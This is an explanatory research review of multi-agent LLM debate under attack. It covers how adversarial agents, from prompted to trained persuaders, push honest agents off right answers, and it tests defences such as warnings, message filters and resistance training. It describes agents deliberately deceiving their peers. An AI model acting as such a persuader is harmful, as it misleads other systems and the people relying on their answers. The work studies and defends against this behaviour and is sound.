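The ceiling problem appears in a real experiment. In the first exchange, the uniform panel changed about 12 of every 100 answers, and 11 of the new answers were wrong. The attacked panel changed 44, and 40 were wrong. About 90% of each panel's changes were harmful, but the attacked panel made almost four times as many harmful changes. With an honest newcomer, the Llamas changed 42 answers, and 27 of those became right.

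Many harmful changes only replace one wrong answer with another. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, a follow-up by the same team (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), counted lost right answers separately. In the first exchange, the Llamas lost 8.8% of their right answers on the uniform panel, 6.5% with an honest gpt-oss and 30.9% with an adversarial one.

A tester should expect a high harmful-revision rate, the share of changes that end in a wrong answer, even before adding an adversary. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) introduced the measure and applied it to uniform debates and to single models revising their own work. The rate was above 50% in all 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method. On the same MATH-hard problems, over all four exchanges, it was 79% for GPT-4.1, 73% for gpt-oss and 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

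### How likely an attack has to be

The formula for deciding whether to hold a debate also works for deciding whether to add a newcomer. An honest newcomer brings a bonus and an adversarial one a penalty, both measured against the uniform panel, and the break-even probability of an attack is

*q*\* = bonus / (bonus + penalty).

Nilayam and colleagues calculated this from harmful-revision rates. For the larger Llama, the bonus is 53.9 points and the penalty is 0.9, which gives 98.4%. An operator who relied on that figure would accept gpt-oss unless it was almost certainly adversarial.

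The recommendation is very different when based on final accuracies. An honest newcomer raises the Llamas' accuracy from 42% to 71%, a gain of 29 points, while an adversarial one lowers it to 22%, a loss of 20 points. Adding a newcomer therefore raises expected accuracy if the probability that it is adversarial is below 29/49, or about 59%.

| Original model | From harmful-revision rates | From accuracy after one exchange | From accuracy after four exchanges |
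|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.4% | 78% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 94% | 96% |
| Llama-1B | 76.5% | 54% | 34% |

For both Llamas, part of the drop comes from measuring a share of questions instead of a share of changes, and part comes from continuing the debate for more exchanges. The larger Llamas' accuracy under attack was 34% after one exchange and 24% after two, then levelled off near 22%. An operator who stops the debate after one exchange can therefore accept a riskier new model on the panel.

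Very small penalties also make these thresholds unreliable. The 0.9-point penalty used to calculate the 98.4% threshold is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. GPT-4.1's 96% threshold comes from a penalty of only 0.3 points, and its attacked panel happened to open 0.7 points ahead of the uniform one. Measuring each panel from its own opening accuracy lowers GPT-4.1's threshold to about 87%.

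None of these figures includes the effect of losing a vote to the adversary, which the honest copies can usually outvote only if both are right. Each of the two GPT-4.1 copies is right about 75% of the time. If both are right on 70% of questions, the attacked panel's vote is 70% accurate, the penalty is about 5 points instead of 0.3, and the threshold falls to about 58%. The correction would be small for the larger Llama if its copies mostly get the same questions right.

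The formula also gives equal weight to losing a right answer and gaining one. An operator who gives losses twice the weight of gains would double the penalty, which lowers the Llama threshold from 59% to about 42%.

### When the panel already holds an adversary

An operator may also suspect that one of the existing copies is hostile, without knowing which. To test whether bringing in a different honest model would help, Nilayam and colleagues made one copy adversarial and replaced one of the two honest copies with an honest gpt-oss. They also added 682 science problems from the SciBench benchmark. The table gives the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which every honest agent started with the right answer and at least one finished with a wrong one. The harmful-revision rate is in brackets.

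| Original model and questions | Three honest copies | Two honest copies, one adversarial copy | One honest copy, honest gpt-oss, one adversarial copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-hard | 13.6% (89.1%) | 30.8% (87.2%) | 6.1% (43.7%) |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-hard | 8.7% (73.8%) | 9.1% (72.5%) | 5.4% (55.9%) |
| GPT-4.1, SciBench | 0.4% (60.9%) | 7.3% (64.4%) | 2.6% (56.4%) |

Both measures fell in every setting when gpt-oss joined, and Nilayam and colleagues conclude that an honest model from another family can defend a compromised panel. However, the last column includes gpt-oss among the honest agents. Because gpt-oss rarely changes its answers, the flip rate could fall even if the remaining copy were no better protected.

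The flip rates put limits on this problem. If at least one of two Llamas goes wrong on 30.8% of the questions, each must go wrong on at least 15.4% on average. In the mixed panel, the one remaining Llama can't have gone wrong on more than 6.1%. The two sets of questions differ somewhat, but a gap this wide suggests that gpt-oss did protect the Llama. For GPT-4.1 on SciBench, the same reasoning gives at least 3.6% when there are two GPT-4.1s and at most 2.6% in the mixed panel. On MATH-hard, the limits are at least 4.5% and at most 5.4%. These ranges overlap, so GPT-4.1's apparent improvement there may come entirely from which models the researchers counted.

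GPT-4.1 on MATH-hard is also the setting where the adversary seemed to have almost no effect, raising the flip rate only from 8.7% to 9.1%. But the 8.7% covers three honest agents, and the 9.1% covers only two. If agents lose right answers independently, two agents on the panel without an adversary would have a flip rate of about 5.9%, so the adversary may have raised the rate by about half.

Even so, the total number of right answers was the same with and without the adversary, because the attacked panel lost 78 right answers and gained 78 others. In 16 of the losses, both panels started with a wrong answer and only the clean panel corrected it. In one of these debates, the clean panel moved from a wrong expression with a square root to the correct whole number, while the attacked panel stayed on the wrong answer.

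However, in 28 cases the clean panel abandoned a right answer late in the debate while the attacked panel kept it. GPT-4.1 sometimes changed a correct exact answer to a nearby wrong number, and the adversary's presence seems to have prevented some of these changes. The two effects can cancel out only when there are such errors to prevent. On SciBench, the clean panel almost never lost a right answer, so the adversary's effect on the flip rate was clear.

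Scoring may have created some of these errors. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam and colleagues found that their usual scoring could treat equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. More lenient scoring raised final accuracy on these problems by 2.7 to 6.7 points. Before investigating why an agent abandoned a right answer, a tester should check that the agent didn't just rewrite the answer in an equivalent form.

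Nilayam and colleagues used the same GPT-4.1 panel to test whether a more elaborate attack does more harm. They tried four kinds of message on 100 problems each:

| Adversary's message | Flip rate | Harmful-revision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 7.5% | 75.0% |
| Confident assertion | 5.4% | 83.9% |
| Brief, plausible reason | 5.8% | 68.6% |
| Elaborate false derivation | 10.0% | 67.6% |

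Neither measure rises steadily with the effort put into the message. But each flip rate has a standard error of at least 2 points, and the adversary barely affected this panel. The agents could also check the false maths themselves, so better arguments might still do more damage on questions where errors are harder to spot.

### Diversity or a stronger model

On its own, gpt-oss solves about 80% of the MATH-hard problems, compared with 76% for GPT-4.1 and 44% for Llama-3.1-70B. The June experiments therefore changed two things at once, because the new model came from another family and was also better at maths.

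In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam and colleagues separated the two by varying the newcomer's advantage, meaning its opening accuracy minus the original model's. The gain in this table is the original agents' improvement over the first exchange, minus a uniform panel's improvement. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that the original agents corrected when the honest newcomer had opened with the right answer. The last column gives the share of right answers they gave up when an adversarial newcomer had opened with a wrong answer.

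| Original model | Newcomer | Advantage (points) | Correction rate | Gain (points) | Right answers lost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-7B | −9.7 | 14.7% | +1.0 | 1.5% |
| Qwen-7B* | Llama-8B | −4.8 | 36.9% | +0.6 | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | −3.5 | 32.5% | −0.1 | 1.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.5 | 83.3% | +4.8 | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | gpt-oss-120b | +4.3 | 83.1% | +4.8 | 9.9% |
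| Llama-8B* | Qwen-7B | +4.8 | 78.5% | +3.6 | 25.2% |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen-72B | +7.1 | 52.2% | +3.4 | not tested |
| Qwen-7B | Gemma-3-12B | +9.1 | 62.2% | +7.9 | 2.6% |
| Qwen-72B | gpt-oss-120b | +14.7 | 63.0% | +11.1 | 2.3% |
| Qwen-7B | gpt-oss-120b | +21.5 | 60.4% | +16.9 | 6.0% |
| Llama-1B* | Gemma-2B | +23.3 | 17.9% | +5.0 | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | gpt-oss-120b | +36.0 | 71.0% | +28.2 | 30.9% |

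\* GSM8K; the other rows use MATH-hard.

Adding weaker models to the panel brought almost no gain, even though they came from other families. When the added model was stronger, the gain was roughly its advantage multiplied by the correction rate. For Llama-3.1-70B, that product is 36.0 × 0.71, or 25.6 points, close to the actual gain of 28.2.

Part of this fit is automatic, because the gain and the correction rate come from the same answers. A fairer test used Qwen-7B's correction rate with Gemma to predict Qwen-7B's gain with gpt-oss. The predicted gain was 15.1 points, and the actual gain was 16.9.

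So strength explains most of the benefit, though perhaps not all of it. The best evidence that diversity has a separate effect is that Qwen-7B gains 3.4 points from the larger Qwen and 7.9 from Gemma, though Gemma's advantage is only 2 points bigger. Nilayam and colleagues find no clear difference between the two correction rates, whose intervals overlap. But in their counts, Gemma was right while Qwen-7B was wrong on 16.5% of all occasions, compared with about 11.5% for the larger Qwen. A model from another family may give a debater more chances to correct its mistakes than a similarly accurate model from its own.

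One comparison of this kind can't rule out model strength as the cause. A proper control would compare two panels that differ only in the third model, and repeat this for several families. Both newcomers would be honest and equally accurate on the test questions, but one would come from the original family and the other from a different one. Any difference between the panels would then be due to something other than strength.

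Tieman and Markou (2026) ran a similar control for plain votes in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They measured how differently 38 models write by testing how poorly their replies to the same prompts compress together. They then compared five-model panels chosen for diversity with equally capable panels. The diverse panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. Diversity therefore has some value of its own in a vote, but the models in that experiment did not exchange arguments or face an adversary.

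Varying the prompts is a poor substitute for varying the models. When Nilayam and colleagues gave three copies of Gemma different instructions and levels of randomness, at least one copy's first answer was right on 70.0% of problems, up from 67.8% with identical copies. But the average copy became less accurate, and the share of problems with at least two right answers never exceeded 63.7%, compared with 67.9% for identical copies.

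A model added to defend a compromised panel also seems to need to be strong. Qwen-7B was 10.8 points less accurate than Gemma-3-12B on 300 questions that require combining several facts. When Qwen replaced one honest Gemma on a panel with an adversarial Gemma, the remaining honest Gemma did 5.0 points better after one exchange but 3.0 points worse after four (95% interval from 8.4 points worse to 2.5 better). This was a single run, but it gives no sign that diversity alone protects a panel for long.

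### Whether stronger newcomers make worse adversaries

Nilayam and colleagues found that agents tend to lose more right answers to an adversary with a larger advantage, and they warn that the newcomer that helps most can also do the most harm. But the model being attacked may matter more than the attacker's advantage. The three highest losses in the table, between 25% and 31%, were all in Llama models, which faced three different newcomers. No other model lost more than 10%. Qwen-72B gained 11.1 points from an honest gpt-oss and lost only 2.3% of its right answers to an adversarial one.

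An adversary can also do harm without being more capable than the other debaters. By the fourth exchange on the 300 multi-fact questions, the weaker Qwen adversary had lowered the Gemma models' accuracy by 4.5 points, and an adversarial copy of Gemma had lowered it by 9.5 points. A test that only includes adversaries that run on a different model would miss the more damaging attack.

Speaking order can also change a strong member's influence. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) put one strong agent on a panel with two copies of a weaker model and had them speak in turn. Across ten pairings of models, when the strong agent spoke last, it had less influence and the panel was less accurate. Telling the strong agent to be less agreeable partly restored its influence and the panel's accuracy. These panels had no hostile members, but an operator who lets a strong newcomer speak first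 would presumably give a hostile one the same advantage.

### Asking the stronger model alone

If most of the benefit comes from one strong member, the operator could ask that model directly. The vote of two Llamas and an honest gpt-oss was 71.6% accurate after four exchanges, below the 80% that gpt-oss achieves alone with one answer. A panel of two GPT-4.1 copies and one gpt-oss reached 81.3%. Nilayam and colleagues found that, across the nine pairings with a stronger newcomer, debate used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as one call to that newcomer. The panel's best round was more accurate than the single call in only three of the nine pairings.

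*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) argues for mixing model families because models with different training can cover one another's weaknesses. Its method picks a model at random from a pool each time an agent writes. Later, *M3MAD-Bench* found that mixed debates mostly bring no improvement. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, found that a vote among three different models beat the strongest of the three in 9.95% of combinations on MMLU-Pro, 4.68% on TruthfulQA and 0.61% on the multi-fact questions. In every combination, another member correctly answered at least one question that the strongest missed, but voting seldom produced a net gain.

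Newer models show the same weakness in open discussion. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) formed teams of four from a pool that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Without a hint about which member was best, the teams scored below that member on all five benchmarks, by 10.5 points on MATH-500 and by 0.5 to 2 points on the other four.

In separate tests with smaller models, one saboteur did little damage when the team had to rank survival items. Pappu and colleagues suggest that the agents' tendency to compromise weakens the influence of both experts and saboteurs. This may not protect a team on ordinary debate questions, because agents can't settle halfway between two options the way they can between two rankings.

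A panel offers some protection against a hostile model. If gpt-oss is hostile and works alone, every answer is wrong, whereas two Llamas beside it still get about 22% right. With accuracies of 80% for gpt-oss alone, 71% for the mixed panel and 42% for the Llamas, asking gpt-oss alone is best if the chance that it is hostile is below about 29%. The mixed panel is best between 29% and 59%, and leaving gpt-oss out is best above that. The middle range is probably narrower in practice, because the attacked panel's vote can't be more accurate than the Llamas' own answers.

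With GPT-4.1 as the original model, using a mixed panel to protect against a hostile gpt-oss sacrifices almost no accuracy. The mixed panel does about as well as an honest gpt-oss alone, and its GPT-4.1 members stay near 75% accuracy if gpt-oss is hostile. The main drawback is therefore the extra computing.

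## Testing against better arguments, and adding warnings and training

Most of the adversaries described so far relied on a simple prompt. A determined attacker could also choose the best of several arguments, look up supporting material, or train a model to persuade. Nilayam and colleagues saw no consistent gain from more elaborate messages, but their adversary hardly affected that panel whatever it wrote. Other tests suggest that results from a simple prompted adversary can understate the risk considerably.

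### Better drafts and background text

Amayuelas and colleagues tried to strengthen the adversary's arguments on TruthfulQA in two ways. In the first, the adversary wrote several drafts at each step. A judge model compared each draft with a one-line statement in favour of the right answer, and the adversary sent the draft that did best. In the second, the adversary received background text from web pages about the question.

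The table gives the changes in vote accuracy and in agreement with the adversary over two exchanges.

| Model | Adversary | Vote accuracy (points) | Agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Original | −25.6 | +40.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Best draft | −32.4 | +30.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Background text | −23.3 | +39.0 |
| GPT-4o | Original | +2.6 | −10.4 |
| GPT-4o | Best draft | −5.0 | −9.2 |
| GPT-4o | Background text | +0.5 | +2.5 |

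Choosing the best draft made the result about 7 points worse for both models. GPT-4o's panel, which had gained accuracy under the original attack, now lost some. With only 100 questions, either model's gap could be due to chance, but *Persuasion from Within* found an effect in the same direction in a larger test. In that test, a prompted adversary left the honest agents 61.0% accurate. Choosing among ten drafts by the 2024 method lowered that to 57.8%, and a version from Kraidia and colleagues lowered it to 56.4%.

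Background text made little difference to accuracy, possibly because the web pages mostly supported the right answer, which would make them a poor source of arguments for a wrong one. The comparison with the original attack may also be uneven, because the figures 0.5 and 23.3, like some of the earlier GPT-4o figures, can't come from five complete runs of 100 questions.

Kraidia and colleagues, however, report that both methods can strengthen an attack by making flawed arguments look more credible, even when the retrieved text is of low quality. If so, an adversary may benefit from appearing to have sources, whether or not they support its claim. A tester could check this by running the same adversary with relevant text, irrelevant text and no text.

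### An adversary trained to persuade

Training a model to persuade can do far more damage. *Persuasion from Within* put one adversary on a panel with three honest copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and ran 400 MMLU-Pro questions three times. The table shows the honest agents' average final accuracy.

| Adversary | Honest agents' final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Prompted | 61.0% |
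| Strongest earlier attack, also a trained persuader | 42.8% |
| New trained persuader | 25.4% |

The prompted adversary lowered the honest agents' accuracy by 8 points, and the new persuader lowered it by more than 43. On four question sets it had not trained on, the new persuader lowered accuracy by 38 to 53 points. But training doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. Another persuader, from earlier work, left accuracy at 60.1%, about the same as the prompted adversary did.

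The researchers counted only the three honest agents' answers, so none of the decline comes from losing a vote to the adversary. The accuracy of those agents' majority vote fell from 69.1% to 25.6%. In a real panel, the adversary would vote too, and the operator wouldn't know which vote to ignore.

The honest agents were easier to mislead than those in most other tests. One of the three was instructed to be "EXTREMELY SUGGESTIBLE" and to prefer other agents' answers to its own. That can't account for the whole result, because the three agents averaged 25.4%, so the other two averaged at most 38% even if the suggestible one got every question wrong. But each time the suggestible agent switched to a wrong answer, the other two had one more wrong answer to read, so a panel without it would probably have lost less accuracy.

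The agents also had to reply with an argument of one to three sentences and an answer, which left little room to check anything. In one debate, the question was what Python returns for the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4. All three honest agents first gave the correct answer, 10. The adversary asserted that the numbers add up to 12, and an agent without the suggestible instructions agreed and changed its answer.

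Larger models with room to reason might resist adversaries better. The GPT-6 Astra panel described earlier lost only 2 of 61 right answers to three colluding adversaries, but those adversaries were only prompted. The result shows that the panel withstands a low-effort attack, but a better-prepared attacker could do more damage.

### Warning the honest agents

An operator can protect a debate by adding an outside agent to review it or an honest model from another family. The operator can instead try to make the existing honest agents harder to mislead, and the easiest way to try this is to warn them.

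Amayuelas and colleagues added one sentence to the request that honest agents receive at each exchange, warning them that some agents "may be trying to confuse you" and lead them to the wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, the warning generally raised the vote's accuracy and lowered agreement with the adversary, but not for all five models. Amayuelas and colleagues concluded that a simple alert is not enough, which agrees with what Kraidia and colleagues found.

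The warning doesn't identify the adversary or explain how to detect it, so it applies equally to the adversary's response and the other honest agent's. An agent that takes the warning seriously may keep a right answer, but it may also reject a correction. The 2024 test compared attacked panels with and without the warning, so it can't show whether the warning would make a panel with no adversary less accurate.

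Even a warning that identifies the adversary can fail. In the pipe problem, Wiesmeier and colleagues warned the leader about its only adviser, yet GPT-4o mini as leader still rejected the wrong answer less than half the time. An operator who knew which agent was the adversary would remove it rather than warn the leader.

### Filtering messages and training resistance

*Persuasion from Within* also tested defences that don't depend on the agents heeding a warning. Three of them hide certain replies from an honest agent before it revises its answer:

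- A support filter hides the dissenting reply whose answer has the fewest backers.
- A confidence filter hides replies from agents that are less confident than the reader, judged by the probability each model gives its own answer.
- A quality filter asks a separate model to score the replies, and hides the lowest one if it scores below the reader's own.

The fourth defence retrains the honest agents. The researchers ran the persuader against them and saved the text each agent read before replying. They then had the agent's model write at least four new replies to that text. A reply counted as "consistent" if its answer matched the agent's answer at the same point in a debate on the same question without an attack, and as "swayed" otherwise.

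This produced 6,296 pairs of one consistent and one swayed reply, of which the researchers used 5,652 for training. They adjusted the model with direct preference optimisation, a standard method for teaching a model to favour one reply over another. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

−log σ(β × [log(*P*<sub>c</sub> / *P*⁰<sub>c</sub>) − log(*P*<sub>s</sub> / *P*⁰<sub>s</sub>)]).

Here *P*<sub>c</sub> and *P*<sub>s</sub> are the probabilities that the model being trained gives to the consistent and swayed replies, and *P*⁰ marks the original model's probabilities. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set at 0.1, controls the strength of the training signal. The quantity falls as the model shifts probability from the swayed reply to the consistent one.

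This procedure never uses the correct answer, so if an agent would have been wrong without the attack, it learns to give the same wrong answer under attack.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Support filter | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Confidence filter | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Quality filter | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Resistance training | 71.3% | 68.8% |

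The filters barely lowered accuracy when every agent was honest, but even the best of them recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the adversary. The support filter is less reliable once an honest agent has adopted the adversary's answer, because that answer then has more support and the filter may hide a different reply instead.

Resistance training removed nearly all of the accuracy loss. It also raised accuracy from 42.8% to 68.1% against the strongest earlier attack, although the agents had trained only on an earlier version of the new persuader. This makes it less likely that they had just learned to recognise one adversary's style.

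However, the researchers did not retrain the persuader against the defended agents. A real attacker could do this, so 68.8% is probably too optimistic an estimate of long-term protection.

The small gain without an attack doesn't prove that the trained agents still learn from one another. Part of it may have come from the suggestible agent becoming less likely to give up right answers. And since all the honest agents ran on the same model, they may have had little to gain from each other's answers. If honest debate doesn't improve a panel's accuracy, its agents can ignore one another without making the panel less accurate.

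### Training agents to accept corrections too

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, argue that training only for resistance makes models reject correct peers. Their method trains models both to resist and to accept persuasion, using conversations between two small models about trivia questions.

At each turn, the software collects several alternative replies. Some come from prompts that tell the model to persuade by logic, emotion or credibility, and others from prompts that tell it to accept or resist persuasion. Each reply then gets a score:

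score = 1 if the reply's answer is right, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all the replies that directly follow it.

A reply can therefore score well without containing a right answer if it leads to right answers later. The software pairs alternative replies to the same message and marks the higher-scoring one as better. In some pairs the better reply keeps a right answer, and in others it gives up a wrong one. Balanced training uses equal numbers of both kinds.

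The table shows results for Llama-3.1-70B. The first column shows how often the model adopted misinformation from an adversary that argued with it over several rounds. The other two columns come from a separate set of trivia conversations. Half of these offered the model a wrong answer in place of a right one, and the other half offered a right answer in place of a wrong one.

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction |
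|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training only for resistance gave the lowest misinformation rate, but the model accepted corrections less than a quarter as often as before. Balanced training lowered the misinformation rate nearly as much and improved both other measures.

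Stengel-Eskin and colleagues next paired the 70B model with an untrained Llama-3.1-8B in discussions of up to four turns. Neither model was adversarial. The table gives their average accuracy on 1,000 trivia questions after discussion.

| Training of the 70B model | 8B model speaks first | 70B model speaks first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 68.7% | 71.7% |
| Accept only | 71.7% | 66.0% | 68.8% |
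| Resist only | 53.1% | 50.9% | 52.0% |
| Balanced | 75.1% | 73.2% | 74.1% |

Order matters because, after both models give their opening answers independently, the one that spoke first is also the first to read the other's answer and respond. An untrained 70B model in that position often switched to its weaker partner's answer. Balanced training helped almost entirely by preventing this. The gain was 4.5 points when the 70B model spoke first and 0.3 when it spoke second. The same pattern appeared on commonsense questions, although the training had used only trivia.

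The 20-point drop after resist-only training is a poor measure of the harm from stubbornness, because the training also made the model worse at answering alone. Its average accuracy on trivia before any challenge was 44%, compared with 73% for the original model. In some training runs, it had learned to refuse to answer.

The evidence of a trade-off is clearer for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Resist-only training raised how often it kept right answers from 27% to 55%, but cut how often it accepted corrections from 59% to 19%. After balanced training, it kept right answers 62% of the time and accepted corrections 60% of the time.

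These results are compatible with those in *Persuasion from Within*, because the two kinds of resistance training differ. *Persuasion from Within* trained agents to give the answer they would have reached in an honest debate, which may have involved accepting a correction. Stengel-Eskin's resist-only training contained no examples of accepting one. It also used replies generated with a prompt that told the model always to disagree, which probably made the result worse.

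Balanced training should not protect a model against a wrong answer that it already considers plausible. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues predicted with 96% accuracy when a trained Llama-3.1-8B would switch answers. Of the factors they examined, only the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative had a significant effect. The confidence the other agent expressed had no clear influence, so the training should help against an adversary that merely sounds confident.

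TruthfulQA consists of questions with such answers, and balanced training gave mixed results on it. The rate at which models adopted misinformation fell from 38% to 28% for the 70B model, but rose from 31% to 55% for Mistral-7B and from 33% to 45% for Llama-3.1-8B. The rate for the smaller Llama varied a lot between training runs. An operator who tested the defence only on other trivia questions would have missed these increases.

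### What a defence has to show

A useful defence reduces the loss under attack without lowering accuracy in honest debate. A tester can check both by running the same questions through four panels, honest and attacked, each with and without the defence. A tester who left out the honest panel without the defence could blame the defence for the kind of loss that Wynn and colleagues found in honest debate.

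If a defence does cost something in honest debate, the earlier break-even calculation applies again. A defence that saves *b* points on an attacked panel and costs *c* on an honest one raises expected accuracy only if the chance of an adversary is greater than

*c* / (*b* + *c*).

If a defence raises accuracy by 20 points under attack but lowers it by 5 points otherwise, it improves average accuracy only when more than one panel in five contains an adversary.

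The defended panel also has to be more accurate than a vote on its own opening answers, because that vote removes the persuasion effect without any training. The tester should let the attacker adapt to the defence, at least by trying new arguments against the defended agents.

Finally, the test must use an honest panel that benefits from debate. A defence that made agents ignore all their peers could pass the test on three copies of Llama-3.1-70B, but it would lose the 29 points that the Llamas gained from an honest gpt-oss-120b in Nilayam and colleagues' experiments.
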